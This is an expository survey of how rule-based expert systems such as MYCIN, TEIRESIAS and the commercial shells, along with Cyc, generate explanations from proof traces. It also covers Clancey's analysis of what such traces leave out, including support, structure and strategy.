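# Proof traces and explanations in knowledge-based systems, with Cyc as the main case

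## Knowledge bases, inference and the people who ask for explanations

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that answers questions by applying rules to facts, both written by people in a formal language. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) dates the general use of the name, and of the closely related "expert system", to around 1975. Such a program reaches its answer in separate steps, so it can record each step and print the list afterwards. Builders offered that list to users as an explanation.

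The list can be entirely correct and still be useless to the person who asked for it. An expert system's explanation facility is the part that answers users' questions about what it asks, what it concludes or how it works. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) judged that the facilities of their day suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it, because users received the detailed steps of the program's work and hardly anything else.

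Two systems illustrate the problem at very different scales. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised physicians on diagnosing infections and choosing drugs to treat them. The program printed questions about a patient and the physician typed the answers. The physician could also interrupt to ask for the program's reasoning.

Cyc is an attempt to write down the general knowledge that people take for granted. Douglas Lenat founded the project in 1984, and his company, Cycorp, took it over at the end of 1994. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu (2025) estimates that Cyc contains about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. Liu judges that it failed as a way to reach general intelligence, which is a separate matter from how well it can explain an answer.

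### Facts, rules and inference

A fact is a statement that the system takes as true, such as "John has no job". A rule says that if certain conditions hold, a conclusion follows. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints one of MYCIN's rules in full. If an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and is a coccus (round), the rule concludes, with a strength of 0.8, that the organism is Neisseria. Cyc's rules are about more everyday matters. Lenat (1995) gives the example that you have to be awake to eat, so a program that knows Mary is eating can conclude that she is awake.

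A knowledge base stores facts and rules, and an inference engine applies the rules to the facts to reach conclusions. MYCIN's builders kept the two apart so that they could change a medical rule without changing the procedures that used it. Their programming language, LISP, let them treat a rule both as code to run and as data to inspect, and explanation depends on this. If a programmer had written the same medical knowledge into ordinary code, the program could have followed it but would have had no readable rules to print.

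An inference engine can work through its rules in two directions. An invented example with two rules and three facts about a welfare benefit illustrates both. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of the field, includes part of a session with a similar benefits adviser.

- Rule 1: If a person is unemployed and has paid contributions, then that person is eligible for the benefit.
- Rule 2: If a person has no job and is available for work, then that person is unemployed.
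- Fact A: John has no job.
- Fact B: John is available for work.
- Fact C: John has paid contributions.

Someone now asks whether John is eligible. Backward chaining starts from the question and works back towards the facts:

1. The goal is "John is eligible". No fact matches it, so the engine searches for a rule whose conclusion does. Rule 1 matches, with John as the person.
2. The conditions of Rule 1 become new goals. The first is "John is unemployed". Again no fact matches, but the conclusion of Rule 2 does.
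3. The conditions of Rule 2 become goals in their turn. Facts A and B match them, so the engine concludes that John is unemployed.
4. The engine returns to the remaining condition of Rule 1. Fact C matches it, and the engine concludes that John is eligible.

If Fact B had been missing, a consultation program such as MYCIN would have stopped at the third step and asked the user whether John was available for work. During a session, users may therefore want to know why the program needs a piece of information, and at the end they may want to know how it reached its answer.

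Forward chaining works in the opposite direction. The engine starts from Facts A and B, applies Rule 2 to conclude that John is unemployed, then combines this with Fact C and applies Rule 1. It can do this without being asked a question, but it also draws every other conclusion it can, wanted or not. This is a serious problem in a large knowledge base. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) estimate that a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc could yield tens of billions of new conclusions, and say that Cyc mostly works on questions people ask it.

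Both directions establish the same proof. A proof is a chain of steps, each licensed by a stated inference rule, that leads from premises to a conclusion. An inference rule in this sense belongs to logic and holds for any subject matter, whereas Rules 1 and 2 are about benefits. The one at work here is *modus ponens*: from P, and "if P then Q", conclude Q. The proof that John is eligible has five lines:

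1. John has no job. (Fact A)
2. John is available for work. (Fact B)
3. John is unemployed. (lines 1 and 2, by Rule 2 and *modus ponens*)
4. John has paid contributions. (Fact C)
5. John is eligible for the benefit. (lines 3 and 4, by Rule 1 and *modus ponens*)

A proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true. If a clerk recorded John's contributions wrongly, the five-line proof is still valid, but John may not be eligible. Most of the reasoning MYCIN and Cyc produce is also less strict than a proof. MYCIN's rules have numerical strengths, and Cyc's rules are mostly generalisations with exceptions ("people love their children"). Lenat and Marcus therefore call the resulting chain an argument and reserve "proof" for the strict case.

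### What the program did, why the answer follows, and what a person understands

Someone who asks a system for an explanation may want any of three things, and much of the trouble with explanation facilities comes from supplying the wrong one.

One is the record of the goals the program set up, the rules it ran, their order and the values they used. In a rule-based system, this record is the rule trace. *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* (Darlington, 2008) describes it as a history of the rules the system invoked during a consultation. A full record also includes failures. MYCIN stored whether each rule it tried had succeeded and, if not, why.

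The logical grounds of the conclusion are the facts and rules from which it follows, in John's case the three facts and two rules above. Backward and forward chaining take the steps in a different order, so they leave different records of John's case, but the grounds are identical. Buchanan and Shortliffe likewise observe that, for chaining in general, the validity of the argument is the same either way, although the system behaves quite differently.

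Suppose the knowledge base also had a rule that made pensioners eligible, and the engine tried it before Rule 1 and found that John had no pension. That failed attempt is part of the record but not part of the grounds for his eligibility. If John did have a pension, there would be two independent sets of grounds, but an engine that stopped at the first success would record only one.

Another kind of account is one that a particular person understands. John already knows that he has no job, so he may only need to be told that he qualifies because he has paid in and is available for work. The five-line proof would then add nothing for him. But if he is puzzled that availability matters, he needs the reason for Rule 2, which is some fact about what the benefit is for. This is in neither the record nor the grounds, because whoever wrote the rule did not write down the reason.

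*A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) defines explanation entirely by its effect on the receiver. To explain something is to set it out so that the receiver understands it, knows more about it afterwards, and finds that it meets their expectations. The review also separates description, which displays the knowledge base or the intermediate results, from comprehension, which helps the user see how each finding affects the conclusion. By this definition, a printed trace is not an explanation until somebody has understood it. A weakness of the definition is that a false but fluent account could also meet a reader's expectations, so testing a reader's understanding cannot replace checking the account against the record of the inference or the grounds for the conclusion.

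Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc produces a complete, auditable trace of the reasoning behind every argument, with the source of every fact and rule. In the same paper, they say any trustworthy system must also give explanations that are as concise as the occasion allows and leave out what the user already knows. A complete trace does little to meet this second requirement, because Cyc's arguments, they say, often run to a hundred steps.

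Artificial intelligence researchers also use the word "explanation" for a hypothesis that accounts for an observation. In Southwick's example, rain outside explains why a dog comes in soaking wet. A diagnosis explains symptoms in the same way. An explanation facility instead shows how the system got from the symptoms to the diagnosis.

### Who asks, and what for

Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, list five overlapping reasons for wanting a system to explain its reasoning: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Southwick's list is shorter and divides the reasons slightly differently. Sorting the reasons by what the asker intends to do with the answer leaves four purposes, each with a typical audience.

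The knowledge engineer, who writes and corrects the knowledge base, also debugs it. Knowledge bases grow a few rules at a time, and a new rule can lead to errors in conclusions that used to be correct. If the system wrongly turns John down, the engineer has to find the condition that failed and the rule it belonged to. The full record of the inference, including dead ends and internal rule names, is the right document for this.

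Domain experts, such as physicians or benefits officers, are mainly responsible for checking answers because they can tell a sound rule from an unsound one. They need to see each of the grounds for an answer separately, so that they can accept or reject it. In a 1973 essay that impressed the MYCIN group, Gorry, who was working on a medical adviser at M.I.T., argued that the program should identify the facts and steps of a deduction so that the expert could correct them. Darlington, summarising later research, reports that expert physicians use explanations to resolve disagreements with the system, verify its advice and explore other diagnoses.

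Explanations meant to persuade are for the end user, who has to decide whether to act on the system's answer. In a survey of 200 physicians by the Stanford group, good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The survey shows what physicians said they wanted, but gives little evidence about which explanations would have helped them.

Persuading users can also conflict with helping them check the answer. Lacave and Díez observe that without an explanation, users cannot reject a wrong recommendation and hesitate to accept a right one, so a good explanation should sometimes lead the user to reject the system's answer. Southwick warns that some explanations leave people satisfied with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. He proposes a stricter test, which is whether the person can act on the conclusion or refute it.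 This matters in practice for physicians, who are morally and legally responsible for the treatment whatever the program advised.

An expert who reads a rule can supply the reason behind it from memory, but a student cannot. MYCIN's rules did not include the knowledge of why their conclusions followed from their conditions, and *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* identifies this as an especially severe limitation in teaching.

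One explanation is unlikely to serve all four audiences. The engineer needs to see the failed rules, which would overwhelm an end user. Vocabulary also differs. In *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983) pointed out that computer science and medicine have different terms and that people are most comfortable with those of their own field. As a partial remedy, they proposed that the system keep explanations at the finest level of detail anyone might want, which for debugging meant single rules and tasks, and produce higher-level versions from the same record by leaving detail out. This deals with excess detail well enough, but it can't supply the reason for a rule if nobody entered it.

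Knowing the audience is also not enough to decide what to print, because members of the same audience differ. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, argue that a system needs a model of each user wherever users vary in their knowledge of the subject or in their goals, plans and preferences. The wording of a question may not show which answer the user needs. Southwick reports an example from Draper, another researcher on explanation, in which a commuter and a tourist both ask "Where does the train leave from?" but need different answers.

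The early builders had no such models, and they began with explanations for programmers. MYCIN's explanation facility started as a debugging command that displayed, in LISP, the rule the program was working on. At their weekly meetings, the group realized that the same rule in English would partly explain to a physician why the program had asked its question, so they translated the debugging output, and this became the first explanation MYCIN gave its end users.

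## How MYCIN explained itself by replaying its rules

Physicians got that translated output by typing RULE when MYCIN asked a question, and the program printed the rule it was working on. This was a reasonable answer, because in 1973 MYCIN asked for information only when a medical rule needed it. But the command could not show why MYCIN was using that rule. A physician might learn that a rule about an organism's category needed the answer and still not know why the category mattered. Shortliffe acknowledges this limit in *Details of the Consultation System* and contrasts RULE with a later command, WHY, which showed the whole chain of reasoning.

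The builders' own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, says that explanation was not a primary aim at first and that the group could not later recall exactly when the idea first came up. Gorry's 1973 essay gave explanation more weight. His group had written a program that used decision analysis to advise on acute kidney failure. Its decisions were good, but Gorry thought the approach was too limited for clinical use, and he named explanation as one of three main problems for its successor. He wanted experts to be able to correct the new program's deductions and users to be able to find out easily what it knew about a subject. The builders wrote that the RULE command fell short of his criteria.

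Four people did most of the work that followed. Randall Davis replaced RULE with WHY, added a second command called HOW, and had MYCIN keep a record that both could search. Edward Shortliffe wrote a program that answered typed questions at the end of a session. To avoid new research on language, he took a colleague's advice and relied on keywords and the small vocabulary of infectious disease. Carlisle Scott took over this program as her master's project and kept extending it for years. William Clancey worked on moving the procedure for choosing drugs from LISP code into rules, where the explanation routines could access it. The four described the result in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (1977), which they later revised as *Methods for Generating Explanations*.

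### The goal tree

Every consultation started from the same rule, whose first condition was that the patient had an organism requiring therapy. To check this, MYCIN had to find out whether any organism was causing significant disease, which depended partly on whether the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could determine where a sample had come from, so the program asked the physician. It also asked for laboratory results straight away, and used its rules only if the physician did not know them. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried its rules first.

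MYCIN kept a record of this activity in what Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each node holds one goal and the question or rules MYCIN used to try to settle it. When a condition in a rule raised a new goal, MYCIN added a node beneath the one that held the rule. In their example, the top goal is an organism's identity. Rule 003 needs the organism's category, so the category becomes a goal one level down. Rule 037 can supply the category, but it depends on whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, which becomes a goal on the level below. No rule settles that goal, so MYCIN asks the physician.

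WHY moves up this tree, from the current goal to the goal above it, and prints the rule that links the two. HOW moves down, from a conclusion to the rules or the user's answers that established it. Davis's draft chapter *Explanation* (1980) treats choosing a framework such as this tree as a central task in building an explanation facility. A non-programmer needs the tree to see how the rules fit together, even though a list of the rules in the order they ran is a complete record.

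Some of MYCIN's questions did not come from the tree. Physicians were annoyed if basic questions came late, so MYCIN asked a few standard ones about each culture and organism at the outset, before any rule needed the answers. If a physician asked WHY at this point, there was no higher goal to show, so Davis wrote a special reply that identified the item as standard information and listed its likely uses. MYCIN graded each use as "very important", "significant" or "relevant" by counting the rules that mentioned the item.

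### From LISP to English

Rule 009 identifies a gram-negative coccus as Neisseria. MYCIN stored the rule's conditions as `($AND (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS))`. CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is considering, and SAME tests whether an attribute of that organism has a given value. The conclusion is `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`. The 800 encodes the rule's strength of 0.8, and TALLY stands for the strength of the conditions.

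The programmers wrote a short English template for every function and attribute used in rules. The template for identity is "the identity of *", and MYCIN replaces the asterisk with a name for the object to give "the identity of the organism". CONCLUDE adds the rest of the sentence, including a phrase that depends on the rule's strength. For Rule 009, MYCIN prints that there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the identity of the organism is Neisseria.

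Templates can also fit inside one another. A function called GRID looks up entries in a table, and its template is "the (2) associated with (1) is known". In one rule, slot 2 holds "list of likely pathogens" and slot 1 holds "the portal of entry of the organism", a phrase that other templates have already put together. The English is stilted, as Shortliffe concedes, but the scheme was easy to maintain. MYCIN's rules drew on a library of only 60 basic elements, so a new rule written with the existing ones needed no new English. This helped as the rule set grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 by 1978. Changing a condition in a rule also changed its printed version, so the explanations continued to match the program.

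The explanation routines used the same regularity to read rules as well as print them. The parts of a CONCLUDE expression always came in the same order, so a routine could find every rule that concluded Neisseria by checking one position in each rule's CONCLUDE expression. WHY used a similar method to separate the conditions MYCIN had already established from those still open.

### Two WHYs and a HOW

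Scott and colleagues print part of a session that begins at MYCIN's fifteenth question, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. This could mean several things, such as "why ask that now?", so MYCIN first restates it as the question it will answer, which is why it matters whether the infection is hospital-acquired.

MYCIN then prints the goal one level up, which is to determine the organism's category, and the rule that connects the two. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning it grows with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the category is Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The rule also lends weak support (0.1) to a different organism, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. MYCIN prints this conclusion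 after the first because it is irrelevant to the goal, and ends with the rule's number, 037.

The physician types WHY again, and MYCIN's explanation moves up another level. MYCIN needs the category to determine the organism's identity. It has established that the blood culture came from a sterile source. If the organism also matches known members of its category in how it grows in air, Rule 003 gives strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) that it is one of them.

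Every line of these answers has a number, which the physician now uses to go further down the tree. The physician enters HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN established the third condition in the first answer, that the organism is facultative. MYCIN replies that Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 that the organism is facultative and 0.2 that it is anaerobic, so it accepted facultative. When the physician asks the same about the gram stain, there are no more rules to trace, and MYCIN replies "You said so" with the number of the question the physician answered, 11.

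### Certainty factors

The numbers in these answers are certainty factors, which run from −1 to 1 and express how strongly the evidence supports a statement. A factor of 1 means the statement is definitely true, and −1 means it is definitely false. Zero means there is no evidence or the evidence is evenly balanced. Physicians could attach a factor to their own answers by entering a whole number between −10 and 10, which the program divided by ten. Shortliffe writes that whole numbers were simpler to enter and discouraged comparisons with probabilities.

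Each rule has a factor chosen by the expert who supplied it, which measures belief in the conclusion if the conditions are certainly true. The conditions are often uncertain themselves, so MYCIN takes the weakest of them and multiplies:

contribution of a rule = the rule's factor × the factor of its weakest condition

Shortliffe works through a rule with a certainty factor of 0.8 and three conditions. The conditions are that the organism is gram-negative (1.0), rod-shaped (0.8) and aerobic (0.6). The weakest condition has a factor of 0.6, so the rule supports its conclusion with a factor of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. MYCIN would not have applied the rule if any condition had a factor of 0.2 or less.

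When two rules support the same conclusion with positive contributions *a* and *b*, MYCIN combines them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). Contributions of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. The first falls 0.6 short of certainty, and the second closes six-tenths of that gap. The order does not matter, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 is also 0.76, and the total cannot exceed 1. MYCIN uses a modified formula for evidence against a conclusion. In one of Davis's examples, 0.8 in favour and 0.2 against give 0.6.

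Users see only part of this arithmetic. When MYCIN prints a rule, it gives the rule's own factor and a matching phrase: "strongly suggestive" from 0.8 upwards, "suggestive" from 0.4 to 0.8, and "weakly suggestive" below that. When a physician asks how MYCIN reached a conclusion, it lists the rules that contributed and the running total after each one. In a sample explanation of whether an organism was *E. coli*, the evidence was the physician's own tentative answer and three rules. The last column below comes from working backwards through the formula and was not part of MYCIN's explanation.

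| Evidence | Factor MYCIN printed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's answer to question 9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rule 021 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Rule 084 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Rule 003 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

Rule 003 also appeared in the session above, where MYCIN printed it with a factor of 0.9. Here it contributed only about 0.42, so its weakest condition must have had a factor of about 0.47. A physician who looked up the rule would read that the evidence was strongly suggestive, but the printed answer would not show that the rule had counted for less than half its stated strength, or which condition was responsible.

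### Questions after the consultation

WHY and HOW explained the reasoning behind the question on the screen. For other questions, and for any question after MYCIN had printed its advice, the physician typed an English sentence into a separate part of the facility, the general question answerer. Scott and colleagues call its techniques crude. The question answerer replaced each word with a standard synonym from a dictionary of about 1,400 words and compared the result with about 50 patterns to identify the type of question. Then it picked out the attributes or rule numbers the physician had mentioned. A routine written for that type of question searched the history tree or the rules and filled in an answer template.

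These routines could explain why something had not happened, which WHY and HOW did not normally do. One physician asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. The program responded that only Rule 033 could have led to that conclusion and offered to explain why that rule had failed. The rule required a round organism, and MYCIN had already recorded that this one was not round. When asked why it had not used Rule 112, the program responded that the rule would have caused circular reasoning and printed the chain of four rules that led from the organism's identity back to itself. If a physician asked why MYCIN had not concluded that the organism was *E. coli* when in fact it had, the program explained how it had reached that conclusion.

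The question answerer had no memory of the conversation, so the physician had to name the organism in full each time. The builders later collected examples of simple questions that could mean four or five things, depending on what the user knew and what the conversation had already covered, and MYCIN often misinterpreted them.

### TEIRESIAS: explanation as a way to find faults

Davis developed WHY and HOW as part of his thesis program, TEIRESIAS, which helped medical experts correct MYCIN's rules without going through a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes explanation as a prerequisite for this, because experts must first find out what a program knows and how it used that knowledge before they can correct it.

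His main example is a session in which MYCIN has named two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert objects that Pseudomonas should not be there and that two other organisms are missing. TEIRESIAS starts with the wrong organism rather than the missing ones because, in past experience, a wrong conclusion often came from a fault that caused several problems at once.

1. TEIRESIAS prints Rule 184, which led to Pseudomonas. The expert accepts the rule but says that its first condition, that the organism's category is unknown, should have been false. MYCIN should have concluded that the category was Enterobacteriaceae.
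2. TEIRESIAS finds the two rules that could have supplied this category and marks the condition that made each one fail. Rule 050, for example, applies only to infections that patients catch in hospital. The expert says that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied to this patient.
3. A rule must therefore be missing. TEIRESIAS asks for one that would establish this category for this patient.
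4. The expert types that if the infection is primary bacteremia (a bloodstream infection) and the site is one of the sterile ones, there is evidence of 0.8 for Enterobacteriaceae.
5. TEIRESIAS translates this into LISP, then back into English for the expert to check. The translation is wrong. It has turned two conditions into four, one of them about hospital infection, which the expert had not mentioned. The expert sees the mistake and corrects it.

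With the new rule in place, the category is no longer unknown, and Rule 184 can't produce Pseudomonas. At the last step, the program showed the expert how it had interpreted a new rule, using the same templates that explained MYCIN's rules to physicians.

The session was real, but Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a rule he had picked to demonstrate many of the program's features. The session shows that the method can work, but not how often experts would succeed with a fault that nobody had planted.

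TEIRESIAS also let users choose how much detail to see. A user could type WHY 4 to move four-tenths of the way to the top of the tree in one answer, then EXPLAIN to cover the same distance in smaller steps. Davis measured distance by the negative logarithm of each rule's certainty factor. A rule that is true by definition has a factor of 1 and a distance of zero, and weaker rules have greater distances. He called the measure clearly imperfect. It treats two rules with the same factor as equally informative, even if the user already knows one of them, and he had no formal justification for taking logarithms of numbers that are not probabilities. He valued it mainly as a way for users to adjust the level of detail.

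### Did the earliest expert systems explain themselves?

Brooke's undated chapter *History*, a survey of explanation in expert systems, argues that the earliest ones had no explanation facilities. Its main example is DENDRAL, a 1960s program that worked out the molecular structure of organic compounds from mass spectrometer measurements. DENDRAL did have a function called EXPLAIN, which printed some internal variables after a run, including a list of chemical groups the program had favoured and a longer list of groups it had ruled out. A chemist could have reconstructed part of a justification from these. Another option printed the current hypothesis at each stage. But DENDRAL took in its data, ran to the end and printed a report, so users could not ask it questions. Brooke found no explanation facility in the published accounts up to 1978.

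Brooke reports that INTERNIST, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine, had nothing close to an explanation system and that its designers never said it did. The survey dismisses MACSYMA, which did symbolic mathematics, in the same sentence, and does not examine INTERNIST in detail.

Brooke then extends the claim to MYCIN, arguing that all its explanations came from TEIRESIAS, a separate tool for knowledge engineers, and that the project did not expect end users to need them. The builders' accounts contradict this. MYCIN's first journal article, in 1973, already included examples of explanations, and the group had translated the rules into English for physicians. *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, which draws on a 1978 article, lists an Explanation Program as one of MYCIN's components alongside the Consultation Program. Brooke is right that the facility grew out of debugging and that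 Davis did much of the work under the name TEIRESIAS. But the claim does not hold for MYCIN, though it does for DENDRAL, if an explanation facility has to answer questions, and probably for INTERNIST.

### The pattern in commercial shells

MYCIN's inference engine was separate from its medical rules, so its builders could replace the rules with others on a different subject. The result, EMYCIN, kept the explanation features almost unchanged. Companies later sold similar packages, known as shells, to customers who supplied their own rules. Tong reported in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* (1990) that almost all commercial shells had adopted MYCIN's approach of generating explanations from a trace. These shells explained why the system was asking a question, how it had reached a conclusion, and what a given rule or variable was.

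APES, a shell that Peter Hammond developed in the early 1980s in the logic programming language Prolog, shows how closely MYCIN's copies followed it. When APES asked whether a patient had a peptic ulcer, the user could type "why". APES answered that aspirin aggravates peptic ulcers and would therefore be unsuitable for the patient, then displayed the rule for recommending drugs that needed this information. After APES had recommended a different drug, typing "how" displayed the rule it had used and the source of each condition. Brooke rates APES as cruder than MYCIN because it had no equivalent of Davis's method for adjusting the level of detail.

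The pattern also spread beyond diagnosis. Tong used it in JEMAH, an English-to-Malay translation system, to show which grammar rules had produced the translation of a word. The names of grammar rules mean little to most people, so Tong wrote a description of each rule and stored it in a separate file. Most commercial shells also explained their rules with text written in advance. Such text usually reads better than the output of MYCIN's templates, but it is easier to get wrong, because an engineer can change a rule and forget to update its description. The system then shows users a description of the old rule.

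### What replaying the rules guarantees

To explain a conclusion, MYCIN displayed the rules it had run to reach it. The explanation routines took these rules from a record the inference engine had made as it worked, and the English came from the LISP code the engine had executed. Davis's *Explanation* puts accuracy first among its design criteria. It mentions the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" and cover over some of MYCIN's less impressive behaviour, which Davis resisted because a debugging tool has to be accurate. The explanations were accurate only about what the program did. If a rule was wrong, the explanation showed it as it had run, and the user had to notice the error.

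When a user asked how MYCIN would settle something later in the session, MYCIN had no record to consult, so a separate piece of code simulated what the inference engine was going to do. Davis warns that almost any change to the engine meant rewriting the explanation routines to match. TEIRESIAS could not explain much of the procedure for choosing the best combination of drugs, because that part was ordinary LISP code.

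Davis assumed that a replay is helpful if its level of detail is right, and he thought this assumption was perhaps what limited his approach most. For a chess program, explaining a move as the best choice gives too little detail, and listing the operations on the computer's registers gives far too much. For some programs, no level of detail would work. A replay of the arithmetic in a statistical diagnosis, for example, would be accurate, but physicians do not reason that way and would learn little from it. Davis concluded that designers had to plan for explanation from the beginning and could not add it to a finished system.

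The method suited MYCIN partly because its chains of reasoning were short. In one of Davis's examples, three WHYs led from a question about a single culture to the organisms that the treatment should cover. An argument of a hundred steps, which is common in Cyc, would require a very long series of WHYs or a very long printout. MYCIN's rules also came from physicians, so another physician could recognise and judge the reasoning in each one. But the rules often left out the medical reasons behind them, a gap that Clancey analysed in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*.

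## What a rule trace leaves out

In April 1975, three months after joining the MYCIN project, William Clancey wrote an essay on why one of the program's simplest rules was so difficult to understand. The rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for young children. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he knew what every word in the rule meant but still could not see why it was correct. MYCIN could print the rule, but nothing in its knowledge base explained why the rule was correct.

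The missing explanation is short. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited reprint of the *Epistemology* paper, sets it out as a causal chain:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug settles in the child's growing bones, through a process called chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth turn dark.
4. Dark teeth are an undesirable change in the body.
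5. The physician should therefore not prescribe the drug.

MYCIN's rule goes straight from the patient's age to the advice against the drug, leaving out the reasons in between. A physician who knows those reasons also knows when to break the rule. The drug can darken a child's teeth, but an infection might kill the child, so prescribing it is sometimes the right decision.

The chain could be much longer. It leaves out how chelation happens and which molecules take part, and a full account would soon reach the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey thinks most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug blackens teeth, because they already know that drugs can have unwanted effects and that black teeth are undesirable. Which steps to include depends on what the listener knows and how deeply they need to understand the reasoning.

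Researchers often called rules like this one "compiled", by analogy with turning readable program code into a form that runs quickly but is hard to read. Clancey found that experts mostly did not start with the full chain and shorten it, although the term implies that they did. Physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly did not go through these steps in practice. The steps from tetracycline to dark teeth are the same for every child, so physicians don't need to think about them each time.

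Some of MYCIN's rules don't need a causal explanation. They identify an organism from its laboratory properties, state common knowledge (such as that a male patient is not pregnant), or follow from a medical definition. For these, it is enough to tell the user what kind of rule it is. Causal rules need a fuller explanation, and even their certainty factors obscure some of the reasoning, because a single number combines how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment.

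### Support, structure and strategy

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into three kinds. One kind, support, is the reason a rule is correct. Rule 543 applies to patients with bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, when MYCIN has only circumstantial evidence about the organism. If the patient is taking corticosteroids, the rule gives evidence of 0.4 for *E. coli* and 0.2 for *Klebsiella*. Its support is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

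Clancey reproduces a session in which MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weak defences against infection. The physician types WHY three times. MYCIN displays a rule linking this question to immunosuppression, another linking immunosuppression to steroids, and then Rule 543. These rules show the physician the whole line of reasoning but don't explain why steroids should suggest *E. coli*.

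Structure is the classification of findings and diagnoses that relates rules to one another. In another MYCIN rule, a white blood cell count below 2.5 is evidence for *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella*. A physician can connect the count to the bacteria through more general concepts. A low count is leukopenia, a form of immunosuppression, and an immunosuppressed patient is a compromised host. Compromised hosts get infections from bacteria already in the body, including the three in the rule. The steroids rule follows the same pattern.

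MYCIN could not point out this similarity. It had no entry for leukopenia, and its knowledge base did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Someone puzzled by the steroids rule first wants to know what part steroids play in an infection, and only later, if at all, how they act on immune cells. Answering the first question means explaining the rule with more general concepts. Clancey remarks that this may seem surprising, since explanations in chemistry usually go into finer detail.

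Strategy is the plan for which goals and hypotheses to pursue first. MYCIN had one, but its builders wrote it into the order of the conditions, or clauses, inside individual rules.

### A plan hidden in the order of clauses

Rule 535 links alcoholism to meningitis. Its conditions are:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
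5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, the rule gives evidence of 0.3 for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* and 0.2 for *E. coli*. MYCIN checked the conditions from first to last, so their order decided which questions the physician would see, even though order makes no logical difference when conditions are joined by "and". The fourth condition is there to stop MYCIN from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic. But it looks just like a medical criterion, and someone reading the printed rule could easily conclude that alcohol affects this infection differently in adults.

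The first and third conditions are part of a larger plan. MYCIN establishes that the infection is meningitis before it considers whether the meningitis is bacterial. Rule 092, the top rule of every consultation, also depends on order. It deals with organisms growing in the patient's cultures, then with any others that the circumstantial evidence suggests, and finally with treatment. Clancey followed the rules down from there and listed MYCIN's main goals in the order in which it settled them:

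1. Is there an infection?
2. Is it bacteremia, cystitis or meningitis?
3. Are any of the cultures contaminated?
4. Do any good cultures show significant growth?
5. What is the organism?
6. If the patient has meningitis, is it bacterial?
7. Which specific bacteria should treatment cover?

The plan moves from broad categories to narrow ones, first for the organisms in the cultures and then for those that only circumstantial evidence suggests. Clancey thought a student could learn from the plan, though he did not consider it a complete model of how physicians think. No rule stated the plan, so MYCIN could not explain why it considered meningitis before bacterial infection.

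Other parts of the order had no purpose. When several rules could contribute to the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order its builders had entered them. In one consultation, it asked about surgery, then neurosurgery, crowded living conditions and alcoholism. Neurosurgery came after surgery because a patient who has had no surgery can't have had neurosurgery. Crowded living conditions came next only because of how the rules were numbered. A rule trace records both steps in the same way, so the reader can't tell which of them was part of a plan.

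### GUIDON and NEOMYCIN

Clancey worked most of this out while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The project was based on the assumption that students could understand and use rules taken from experts. GUIDON also relied on MYCIN's explanation facility, and Clancey was surprised by how little it could help students.

A physician consulting MYCIN wanted advice on one patient, but a student using GUIDON had to learn to diagnose the next patient alone, which meant remembering the rules and knowing what to ask first. GUIDON could not teach a diagnostic plan that MYCIN did not represent explicitly. It also had trouble evaluating a student's questions, because MYCIN worked through every relevant rule in numerical order, which a sensible student would not do.

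An explanation can help students remember a rule without justifying it. Medical students have long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this account, but Clancey notes that it is still a useful memory aid.

Clancey and Reed Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, to make the strategy explicit. MYCIN already had meta-rules, introduced by Davis, which controlled when it used other rules. One meta-rule, for patients with a pelvic abscess, put rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. It did so because Enterobacteriaceae are the more likely cause of pelvic infections, and a physician should consider common causes first. The meta-rule left out both the medical fact and the general principle, so it had the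 same fault as the rules it controlled.

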